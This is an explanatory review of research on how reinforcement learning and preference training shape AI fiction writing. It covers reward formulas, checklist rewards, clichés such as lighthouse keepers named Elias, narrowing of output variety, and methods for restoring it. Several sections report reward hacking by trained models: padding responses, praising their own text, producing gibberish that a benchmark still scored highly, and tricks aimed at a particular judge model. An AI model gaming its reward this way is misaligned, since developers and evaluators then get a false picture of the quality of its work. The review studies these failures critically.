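Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper. The model writes four drafts, and the reward model scores them 9, 3, 3 and 1, for an average of 4. GRPO then calculates each draft's advantage:

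advantage = (score − group average) / group spread

The spread is the standard deviation, which here is the square root of (5² + 1² + 1² + 3²) / 4, or 3.

| Draft | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +5 | +1.67 |
| B | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| C | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| D | 1 | −3 | −1.00 |

The update makes the tokens of draft A more probable and those of the other three drafts less probable, in proportion to the advantages. To keep each step small, the algorithm stops raising or lowering a token's probability once it has changed by a set amount, commonly 20%, from its value when the model wrote the drafts.

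All the tokens in a draft share one advantage, so the update can't distinguish a story's good sentences from its bad ones. If a high-scoring draft ends with a clichéd line about the sea, that line becomes more probable along with the rest of the story. Over many prompts, the line becomes less probable only if it appears more often in low-scoring drafts than in high-scoring ones.

Dividing by the spread also hides how large the differences were. Scores of 4.05, 3.99, 3.99 and 3.97 give the same four advantages, although gaps that small may be noise in the reward model. Baldo and colleagues leave out the division in their training runs.

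The usual formula averages over the length of each draft, so it penalizes each token of a bad story less when the story is long. A token in a rejected draft of 2,000 tokens gets half the weight of a token in an equally bad draft of 1,000. Jia and colleagues describe a variant called DAPO that gives every token in a group equal weight.

The KL penalty often does little to limit these effects. *UniCreative* sets the penalty's strength, β, to 0.001. With the reward gap of 1.10 from the earlier example, the exact solution would make the favored story 3^1,000 times as likely as the other. Training stops long before reaching that ratio, so the size of the change depends mainly on how long the developers train the model.

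### Combining taste with requirements

Many writing prompts contain requirements that a checker can verify but that a reward model trained on readers' choices may overlook. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an advertising slogan that must start with X and have at most 15 words. Its reward model scores a valid 13-word slogan at 8.9 and an invalid 16-word one at 9.0.

RLMR (Reinforcement Learning with Mixed Rewards) pairs a reward model, trained on 200,000 human comparisons, with a language model that turns each prompt into a checklist. A draft passes only if it meets every item. The system subtracts a penalty from every failing draft, just large enough to put all of them below the group's average:

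penalty = (n × v + n × γ − total score) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of drafts, k is the number that fail, v is the highest score among the failing drafts, and γ is the required margin below the average, usually 0.5. If draft A in the lighthouse example breaks the word limit, the penalty is (36 + 2 − 16) / 3, or 7.33, and A's score drops from 9 to 1.67. The advantages become −0.58 for A, +0.96 for B and C, and −1.35 for D. The method never reinforces a draft that breaks the rules, but it can reinforce dull drafts that merely obey them, as it does here with B and C.

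Liao and colleagues compared this with simpler rewards on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Claude models graded the first two columns below, and the last two are tests of instruction following.

| Training reward | WritingBench (out of 10) | Wins against reference answers | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Reward model only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
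| Checklist only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Fixed average of both | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Training with the reward model alone lengthened responses to more than 1,400 tokens on average and made the model worse at following instructions. Liao and colleagues call this reward hacking. But outside judges also rated the writing higher than before, so the problem seems to be at least partly that the training neglected instruction following. RLMR improved the writing scores further and raised IFEval from 83.36% to 86.65%, or about 16 more correct answers on a test of roughly 500 prompts.

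The abstract also reports a 72.75% win rate in pairwise comparisons by human experts, but the results in the paper are lower. On 200 prompts, evaluators preferred RLMR to training on the reward model alone 45.5% of the time, and to the fixed average 33.5% of the time. The rest were ties or losses. The 72.75% equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%, which would be correct if RLMR never lost and each tie counted as half a win. The comparison with the fixed average is the fairer test, because both methods combine the same signals, but the 33.5% means little without the number of losses.

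The preprint *RLMR* (2025) includes an example in which a doctor must answer a patient's thank-you letter using set opening and closing phrases. The model trained only on the reward model wrote a warm letter but left out the opening phrase. The model trained on a fixed average of rewards used both phrases, but the text between them was formulaic. The warm letter still scored higher, 3 points to 2.

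### Drafts that compete with each other

GRPO needs a score for each draft, but a generative reward model usually picks the better of two. Jia and colleagues therefore choose one draft at random from the model being trained as a reference, then give +1 to every draft that beats it and −1 to the others. The reference improves as the model does. A single score can still mislead, since the second-best of four drafts gets −1 when the best is the reference.

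*Rewarding Creativity* uses reinforcement learning to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue a story from an outline, character profiles and the plot so far. The reward model was trained partly on 4,000 comparisons by professional screenwriters. On 300 new prompts, human evaluators preferred the trained model's stories 59.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25.4% of the time.

The framework also weights each response in training according to its entropy, which is low when the model gave nearly all the probability to one token at each step and high when it spread the probability over many. The paper defines these weights for training the reward model, whose verdicts can be right or wrong.

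| Verdict | Low entropy (confident) | High entropy (uncertain) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Confident mistakes and uncertain right answers therefore get the most weight, and confident right answers get the least. The weights are harder to interpret for stories, which are neither right nor wrong, but presumably a draft that beats the reference counts as right. Stories from the full system won 58.9% of comparisons with stories from a version that used equal weights.

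They also beat stories from the same system with a scalar reward model 62.7% of the time, which the paper attributes to the generative model's explicit reasoning. But the scalar model agreed with the screenwriters on only 54.1% of test pairs, compared with 68.3% for the generative one. An informative reward should beat a nearly random one even if the written reasoning contributed nothing.

*UniCreative* adds rules about planning. The model must write an outline before a long piece and must not write one before a short piece such as a greeting, on the theory that planning makes short texts stiff. A draft gets +2 for beating another draft and −2 for losing. It loses 5 points for breaking the planning rule and up to 5 more for a bad length. Without any length penalty, a winning draft that breaks the planning rule scores −3, below the −2 of a losing draft that follows it, so better quality can't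 make up for breaking the rule.

After training, the 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly between planning and writing directly in 91.4% of test cases, up from 74.5%. The paper describes this as an emergent ability, but the reward had penalized every wrong choice during training. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 64.7% to 56.8%, even though its writing scores improved.

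Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, train a reward model without using readers' preferences. They remove some requirements from a prompt and label the resulting response as worse than a response to the full prompt. Training five models against this reward model raised their WritingBench scores by 1.3 to 7.4 points out of 100. The labels don't directly show which of two equally compliant stories a reader would enjoy more, so the gains suggest that WritingBench largely measures whether a text does what the prompt asked.

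### Padding, self-praise and text aimed at the judge

A more serious weakness of WritingBench is that unreadable text can score highly on it. When Jia and colleagues trained a Qwen base model against a scalar reward model, its responses degenerated into largely unreadable gibberish early in training. The trained model still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, above every other model in their comparison, including DeepSeek R1 at 8.55. On the team's own test, it scored 2.83, compared with 3.84 for a model trained on pairwise comparisons. The WritingBench gains that *UniCreative* and Ren and colleagues report are therefore weak evidence of better prose.

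Jia and colleagues also measured self-praise, where a response explains its own merits. It took up 22% of the average response from the model trained on the scalar reward and about 4% from the model trained on comparisons. The scalar reward model had been more accurate than the comparison reward model on held-out creative pairs (64.7% versus 57.5%), so accuracy did not predict which reward would hold up better in training.

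The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the advantage, because the team changed the reward model and the training algorithm together. Much of the advantage also disappeared when both methods started from a model that had already learned from examples. In that setting, human evaluators preferred the comparison-trained model's text in 28 cases and the other's in 18, with 120 ties, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

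Some tricks that models learn serve only to please a particular judge. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a model to write lines of conversation that a small Qwen model would rate highly. The trained model put several alternative lines in parentheses, repeated recent lines word for word and kept reaffirming what the other speaker had said. Adding a reward for suitable length led to new tricks. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to train against. This suggests that a stronger judge would help, but the model had learned these tricks against Qwen, and training against Claude might have produced different ones.

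Baldo and colleagues found signs that the reward model had influenced their model's reasoning as well as its stories. The reward model, taken from LitBench, had been trained on votes from the forum r/WritingPrompts. Over 200 training steps, the share of reasoning texts that named the forum rose from 1% to 59%. The reward model never scored the reasoning, so these mentions must have become more common because they accompanied high-scoring stories or made them more likely.

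Stock plots became more common in the stories. Villains abandoned their beliefs after one short speech. A character's guilty secret turned out to have saved many lives. Heroes founded movements that changed all of society, and in one story only a sheep prevented the destruction of a continent. Fein and colleagues had found that popular stories on the forum often end with a twist, so at least some of these habits seem to exaggerate what its readers enjoy.

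### Fixes during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties as faults appear during training. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent stories along with their scores and looks for faults that the reward model seems to score highly. It can propose one new penalty at a time, and needs evidence from at least two different prompts. A smaller model then checks every draft against the current list and subtracts 0.5 points from the reward for each fault it finds. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled stories triggers it.

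Training with Dynalize ended with a score of 60.5 on the outside benchmark, compared with 54.8 for training on the reward model alone. The reward model, however, gave higher scores to the stories from the run without penalties. Dynalize's score had peaked at 62.1, so the penalties slowed the decline but did not stop it.

The penalties also reflect the preferences of the model that writes them. One discourages formatted documents in the middle of a story, and another discourages invented societies that work as allegories. Both make sense for a model that uses these devices constantly, but the first could also penalize a novel like *Dracula*, which consists almost entirely of documents. The benchmark's model judge may share some of these preferences, so human readers would have to confirm that the stories improved.

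Baldo and colleagues tried correcting the reward model instead, on a second task in which a model acts as a counselor. They added about 15,000 pairs that penalized the known bad habits to the original 30,000 and trained the reward model again. The outside score still rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the new faults were mostly different from the old ones. The retrained reward model was 78.6% accurate and the original 78.5%, so the usual accuracy test did not show whether the correction had worked.

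*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that models trained with DPO also learn to exploit length when training runs long enough.

Some developers use written rubrics instead of a preference model. Baldo and colleagues cite the example of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open model with a reputation for good creative writing. They object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while a preference model can pick up qualities that are hard to list. Other teams divide the reward into parts. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains models to write in the styles of four authors, with separate rewards for style, content and completeness, so a model that copies an author's mannerisms but never finishes the story loses part of its reward.

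### Do newer models write worse?

Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups*, a list of ideas the startup investor wants to fund, includes a call for language models that write well. In it, Jared Friedman argues that models have become worse at writing as they have improved at code and mathematics, because the rewards that make them good at code "actively flatten voice and style". The call, which was on the Winter 2027 list by mid-November 2026, includes no measurements.

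At a meeting with developers in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to complaints about GPT-5.2's prose by saying "I think we just screwed that up", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026). The company had prioritized coding and reasoning. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that Altman described this as a trade-off in resources and expected later versions to write better than GPT-4.5. Friedman's explanation is more pessimistic, because if training for code directly damages writing, extra effort on writing would not help much.

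Nathan Lambert, who helps train the open Olmo models, puts more weight on incentives and preference training. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, he points out that style is one of many post-training goals and is harder to measure than most. Averaging over users suppresses quirks, and annotators paid by the item have a reason to pass over prose that takes time to appreciate. Companies also have little to gain from improving the writing. GPT-4.5 wrote slightly better prose, by Lambert's account, but OpenAI soon withdrew it because it was slow and expensive to run. These pressures would make prose bland even in a model that never trained on code.

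It is unclear from measurements across model versions whether writing has declined. *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) cites a count by Parse of how often the word "I'd" appears in answers to the same 1,500 prompts from four ChatGPT models. The word became much more common in newer versions, a change in style that a reader might find either friendlier or more irritating.

Opinions of individual releases don't show a steady decline either. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* judged it clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at creative writing. On WritingBench, the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 68.6 out of 100, below GPT-4o's 75.5, but the later o3 scored 85.3. Because WritingBench gave high marks to gibberish, these scores can't establish that o3 writes better, but they don't support the idea that more training on reasoning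 steadily lowers writing quality. To measure a trend properly, researchers would need expert readers to compare successive versions blind, on the same prompts.

The checklist-only run by Liao and colleagues is the closest thing to an experiment on Friedman's proposed cause. It trained the model only on pass-or-fail checks, which resemble the tests developers use for code, and the model's wins against reference answers fell from about 35 of 890 to 11. The checks were for writing prompts, not software, so the result may not carry over to training on code. When the team combined the same kind of checks with a reward for writing quality, wins rose to about 103 and instruction following also improved. In this case, checkable rewards made the writing worse only when there was no reward for writing quality, which fits Altman's and Lambert's explanations better than Friedman's.

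## How post-training narrows fiction and spreads clichés

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked current small models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI to write stories, using five simple requests such as "Tell me a story". They collected 1,000 stories per model for each request, or 20,000 in all. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, the word "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

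These words, two more names (Mara and Elara) and six more professions, such as clockmaker and librarian, make a list of 11, and 88.3% of the stories contain at least one of them. Human authors use some of these words too. In a collection of 2,700 recent English novels, the 11 words together occur about 82 times per million words. At that rate, at most about 5% of passages as long as the average AI story (640 words) would contain one.

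### Tracing the lighthouse through the training data

The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its OLMo 3 models, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of these words. The pretraining data does not explain them. "Lighthouse" occurs about 5 times per million words in the pretraining fiction and 3,005 times per million in the generated stories. The post-training data contains 78,958 stories, and the proportion with at least one of the 11 words rose with each stage of post-training.

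| Training stage | Stories | Stories with one of the words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference optimization (DPO) | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

Hamilton and Mimno therefore suspect the later stages, but about 70% of the stories with these words are in the first stage. They also counted only the preferred story in each preference pair. If lighthouses are equally common in the rejected stories, the pairs don't directly train the model to mention lighthouses more often. Since the data are public, someone could test the idea by retraining OLMo without these roughly 3,000 stories.

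The post-training data explain the names better than they explain the lighthouse. "Elara" is almost absent from the novels but occurs 108 times per million words in the post-training stories, while "lighthouse" only rises from 5.5 per million in the novels to 10.1 in the stories. However, many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about characters from games, cartoons and Japanese media, where a lighthouse keeper would be out of place. Lighthouses may be much more common in answers to open requests such as "Write a story", which are the most relevant to this experiment.

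Even a rare habit can become dominant if judges slightly prefer it. In the earlier example, with β = 0.1, the exact solution would raise horizon endings from 4% of stories to 88% if readers preferred them 63% of the time. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that safety also plays a part. Much of the post-training fiction contains copyrighted characters or adult content, and a model that learns to avoid both may fall back on gentle stories, such as one about a man and his lamp.

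OLMo could also have picked up the habit from other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reasoning version of OLMo 3 began its post-training with about 2.3 million examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If other developers also train on AI-written text, a few names and settings could spread between companies without any judge preferring them.

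### What changes at each training stage

Narrowing can affect how a story moves as well as its cast. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue the same human stories: the base model, and the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The stories were 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 written to set prompts in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, where anyone can publish. The researchers cut each story off at four points and compared the models' continuations with the author's.

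A separate model turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The distance between neighboring sentences' embeddings measured how much the theme changed. Dividing the standard deviation of these distances by their average gives a measure of unevenness, which is high for a story that lingers on one subject and then changes abruptly. A classifier labeled the emotion in each sentence. A second kind of embedding, designed to capture style and ignore content, measured how much the stories varied in style and how far they were, as a group, from human writing.

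| *New Yorker* continuations | Human | Base | Fine-tuned | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The base model varied far more in style than the human writers did, so some narrowing was an improvement. But the final model varied only about half as much as the human writers, and its style was further from theirs. The change from the base model to the fine-tuned one is hard to interpret because the base model received only the story's opening, while the later versions also received an instruction in chat format. The later steps don't have this problem, and nearly all the further narrowing happened during DPO.

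The human figure for style also pools many authors, and one novelist's stories would vary less than a whole magazine's. The pooled figure is the right comparison for someone worried about millions of people reading the same model, but it can't show that the model has a narrower range than an individual author. The model's five continuations of the same opening also became more alike, which is a better sign that its own range narrowed. Their variation in style fell to 83% of the base model's after fine-tuning and to roughly 40% after DPO.

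The emotional results are less clear than Li and colleagues suggest. About 20% of sentences in the human continuations showed conflict, compared with 47% in the base model's and 7.5% in the final model's. For surprise and curiosity, the figures were 21%, 33% and 13%. In percentage points, the final model was closer to human writing than the base model on both measures, although the paper describes it as further away. On neutral narration, the two models were equally far from human writing, with the final model 16 points too high and the base model 16 points too low.

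This weakens one of the paper's arguments against the view that post-training tones down overwrought prose as an editor would. In three other model families, the combined share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity fell from 55–68% to 33–39%, close to the 41% in the *New Yorker* authors' own continuations. The paper's other argument is stronger. It is that the stories in *The New Yorker* were professionally edited, and OLMo's style moved away from theirs.

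The trained model wrote much the same way whatever it was continuing, so *New Yorker* fiction lost the most conflict, surprise and curiosity. These made up 41% of sentences in the human *New Yorker* continuations, 26% in the workshop stories and 23% in those from StoryStar. In the final model's versions, they made up around 20% or a little less for all three sources, with a spread of at most 3.3 points. The drop was about 21 points for *The New Yorker* and 6 or 7 for the others. A developer who tested the model only against StoryStar would conclude that it matched human fiction fairly well.

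Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the continuations felt flat. They also did not count clichés or needless explanations, which the professional editors in the LAMP study often removed.

Karouzos and colleagues found that when a model loses variety during post-training depends on its training data. They had versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 answer each prompt 16 times, across 15 kinds of task, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The reasoning version, with its two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and only 4% in DPO. A version trained on broader data lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and 23% in DPO. DPO therefore can't be the only cause of the loss, and it may have less effect on a model that has already narrowed.

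For story prompts, the base model produced about 6.9 effectively different stories in 16 samples, while each trained version produced about 2.6. The trained versions' wording was more varied, though. A language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a developer who looked only at win rates would miss the loss of variety in the stories.

The same study includes models trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and code, without fine-tuning or DPO first. Their stories kept almost all of the base model's variety, and the judge preferred them about half the time. In *Narrative Flattening*, the final stage of reinforcement learning also changed little. Both results are evidence against Friedman's theory that training on code flattens a model's voice, at least for open models of this size.

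### Do judges prefer familiar text?

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the narrowing to the judges. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have encountered before, and that they rate text as better and more truthful when it is easy to process. Judges may therefore choose the more familiar of two equally good texts, a tendency the researchers call typicality bias.

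They use a text's probability under the base model to measure how typical it is. The reward then has two parts:

reward = true quality + α × ln(starting probability)

Here α is the strength of the bias. The exact solution for preference optimization multiplies the starting probability by exp(reward / β). Because exp((α / β) × ln p) is the same as p raised to the power α / β, the result is

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

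Suppose a model begins 60% of its stories with a storm and 40% with a letter, and the two openings are equally good. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 7. The odds of a storm rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁷, or about 17, so about 94% of the stories now open with one. This happens even if no judge dislikes the letter. A perfectly accurate reward model would produce the same result, because it would reproduce the judges' bias.

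To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more probable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. In four other datasets, one labeled by GPT-4, the preferred answer was the more probable one 52% to 62% of the time.

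These estimates don't justify the exponent of 7 in the example. The formula uses the probability of a whole text, but Zhang and colleagues measured α with the average log-probability per token. If two 200-token stories differ only in their openings, averaging divides the difference in log-probability by 200. The exponent becomes 1 + 0.6 / (200 × 0.1), or 1.03, and the openings stay at about 60% and 40%. With the much weaker penalty in *UniCreative*, where β is 0.001, the exponent would be 4 and the storm opening would reach 84%. However, training usually stops well short of the exact solution.

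The measured bias could still have a large effect on stories that are predictable throughout. In the HelpSteer data, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about 1.42 times the odds of getting the higher rating. That is a reward gap of 0.35, and with β = 0.1 the exact solution would multiply the odds of writing such a text by about 33. Typicality bias may therefore explain generally bland prose better than it explains any particular cliché.

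It is also unclear how much of α is bias. Of two equally correct answers, one can be clearer or better organized. Clear answers may also be more probable, so raters who reward clarity would appear to reward typicality. HelpSteer contains answers to ordinary chatbot requests, and readers of fiction might value familiarity less. The critics in Marco and colleagues' data seemed to enjoy surprise.

The lighthouse cliché is also hard to reconcile with the theory that judges pull a model towards what the base model finds most probable. If that were so, the heroes of the model's stories should have common names, but Elias and Elara are rare in OLMo's pretraining data. The theory could still work if the names are unusually likely after a request for a story, or if fine-tuning made them common before the preference stage began.

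*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average reward can by itself make a model collapse onto a few answers, even when the judges are unbiased. Suppose a model ends 60% of its stories at sea, 30% in a forest and 10% in nonsense, and the reward is 1 for either sensible ending and 0 for nonsense. Sea endings appear in the samples twice as often as forest endings, so training reinforces them twice as often and their lead grows, although both get the same reward. The exact solution with a KL penalty would keep the ratio of sea to forest endings at 2 to 1, but a weak penalty does little to preserve it.

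### Similar answers from different models

Readers may find little variety by switching between different companies' models, because the models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

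The models do repeat ideas, but much of the high similarity in these numbers comes from answering the same question. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Their median similarity was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, in a test with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

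The two teams also disagree about the original paper's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues classified 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%, and the rest used many rarer comparisons. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers still varied little.

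People might be just as repetitive, since comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for comparison, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

For *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) gave people and a range of models three standard creativity tests. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*, the difference remained after the researchers allowed for similarities between related models and for differences in how people and models structure their answers. They caution that results on such tests don't prove that models are equally uniform in other creative work.

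*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) provides the best comparison for stories. The researchers took human stories of 200 to 300 words written for 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. They paired human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other to reduce the chance that one writer had copied the other. Annotators then read three stories for a prompt and decided which of two had a plot closer to the third's.

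When the third story was by a model and the candidates were by a person and a different model, annotators chose the model-written candidate 91% of the time. Even when the third story was by a person, they chose a model's story over another person's 73% of the time, though this figure comes from only 11 sets of stories. An automated method that covered far more sets gave a similar figure of 69%.

Models may write something close to the average story for each prompt, which would explain why a human story resembles a model's more than another person's. When points scatter around an average, the squared distance between two of them is typically twice the squared distance from one of them to the average. The average story is therefore closer to most human stories than they are to one another, but a model that always writes it adds nothing to the range of stories available. D K and Hatzel reach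 a similar conclusion about the largest models. The smaller models' plots were also repetitive but less like human plots.

### People who write with AI

A writer who takes ideas from a model may also take on its tendencies. An early experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) showed that stories written with GPT-4's ideas were rated higher but were more alike. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that essays became less diverse in content when people wrote them with InstructGPT, an early post-trained model. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found the same for ideas that people brainstormed with ChatGPT.

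In each of these experiments, the people whose work became more alike had all used the same model. Sharing a model may not be enough to cause this, because another group in Padmakumar and He's study shared the base model GPT-3 and showed no significant loss of diversity. Using different models might make a group's work more varied, but Wenger and Kenett's results suggest that the gain would be small. Individual writers also have little reason to avoid a model's suggestions, because they benefit when a suggestion improves their story, while the loss of variety affects people who read many such stories.

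None of this shows that published fiction has become more uniform. The experiments used short tasks, and the participants had little at stake. A novelist can reject a model's first ideas or use them as a list of things to avoid.

### Evidence against narrowing

Some studies have found that post-training adds little to the uniformity of AI text, or even reduces it. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 features of style, such as bullet points, semicolons and the word "delve into", in text from four base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The two models in each pair didn't differ significantly in how far their frequencies departed from those in human text, and Mahapatra concludes that instruction tuning doesn't make the departure worse.

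The test was too weak to support that conclusion. The average overuse of the features rose in three of the four pairs. In one small OLMo model, it rose from 8 to 105 times the human rate, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). Most of that average comes from headers, which the tuned model used about 2,100 times as often as human writers. When one feature dominates the average this much, a test on 24 features can miss even a very large change. Headers and bullet points are also weak evidence about fiction.

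Mahapatra's figures show that some verbal habits are present before post-training. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human texts did, perhaps because its pretraining data included text by earlier chatbots.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's output. Depending on the model and the data, output can be less or more varied than the text it is meant to match, and fine-tuning can correct both problems. This is consistent with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that the training data matter, and preference optimization could still narrow the output afterwards.

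Studies of novelty disagree more sharply. D K and Hatzel cite two that count word sequences not found in existing text. Lu and colleagues (2025) found that professional authors scored 66% higher than models and that alignment training lowered the models' scores. Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), using a similar measure, found that post-training raised novelty above the average for human writers. Other researchers have found that such counts don't match experts' judgments of creativity. A model can also score high for new wording while repeating the same characters and plots.

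A stronger objection is that much of a base model's variety consists of bad writing. Shypula and colleagues (2025) counted only high-quality outputs and found that preference-tuned models produced more diverse ones than base models did. For example, if only 3 of a base model's 16 drafts are readable, it offers at most 3 stories worth reading. A preference-tuned model whose 16 drafts are all readable but share 5 plots offers more choice, even though its drafts are more alike on average.

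Karouzos and colleagues could separate the two kinds of variety on tasks with checkable answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among correct answers, compared with 38% on a programming test. They had no such check for stories. D K and Hatzel left the 7-billion-parameter base model out of their comparison because it did not write coherent stories. Karouzos and colleagues counted 6.9 effectively different stories for that model, and some of those were probably incoherent too. To find out how much good fiction disappears in post-training, researchers could have readers discard the bad stories from both the base and post-trained models, then measure the variety among the rest.

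## Methods for restoring variety and voice

### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest way to get more varied writing from a trained model is to change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model for five stories instead of one, each with a stated probability, and draws one. The user can also ask only for stories with probabilities below some threshold, and lowering the threshold increases the variety.

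They argue that post-training makes a model give the most typical response to any request. A request for one story therefore gets the stock story, while the most typical response to a request for several stories with probabilities is a distribution close to the one the base model learned. As a check, they had Claude Sonnet 4 name US states with probabilities. The average probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text.

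In one example, the story had to begin "Without a goodbye". The ordinary prompt produced three stories about a woman named Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced one about an email from an old friend, one about the last star going out and one about a DJ who collapses at the turntables.

Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling raised embedding-based diversity to 1.6–2.1 times its level with the ordinary prompt. It also recovered much of the diversity that post-training had removed. On poems, the base version of the open model Tulu 3 scored 45.4% for diversity. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% with the ordinary prompt and about 30% with verbalized sampling.

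People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounted for 93% of the improvement, so the probabilities added little. For stories, asking for a list alone had almost no effect. The paper also reports that human evaluation scores improved by 25.7%. This figure matches the rise in diversity ratings for poems (from 1.90 to 2.39), though it could be mistaken for a gain in quality.

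Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the quality of the outputs. The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered quality, especially in smaller models. Versions that had the model reason first, or continue over several turns, improved quality in the larger models.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found that a prompt asking for all the answers at once, without any probabilities, gave a more diverse set than prompts asking for one or two at a time. Most of their prompts were everyday chatbot requests, such as asking for an easy way to remember the formula for a tangent. Asking for probabilities may add something for stories, as the human ratings suggest, but the evidence for that is one small study.

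The same researchers tested whether switching between models helps. They had 18 models produce 50 answers to each request, then added up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divided by the highest possible total. The best single model scored 23.8%. Picking the best model for each request with hindsight would have scored 33.0%, but a program trained to predict the best model reached only 26.3%.

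### Removing overused phrases

A model can give five varied answers to one request and still give the same five to the next user. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) therefore targets the phrases a model repeats across many stories. It compares word and phrase frequencies in 2,000 of the model's stories with those in human text, and lists the most overused items. Gemma 3 12B used the name Elara about 85,500 times as often as human writers did, though the ratio is so large partly because human writers almost never use the name.

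The obvious way to ban a phrase is to block its first token, but this also blocks innocent words. If "catatonic" begins with the token "cat", banning it also bans cats. The Antislop sampler waits until the whole phrase has appeared, goes back to its first token, makes that token less probable and draws again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

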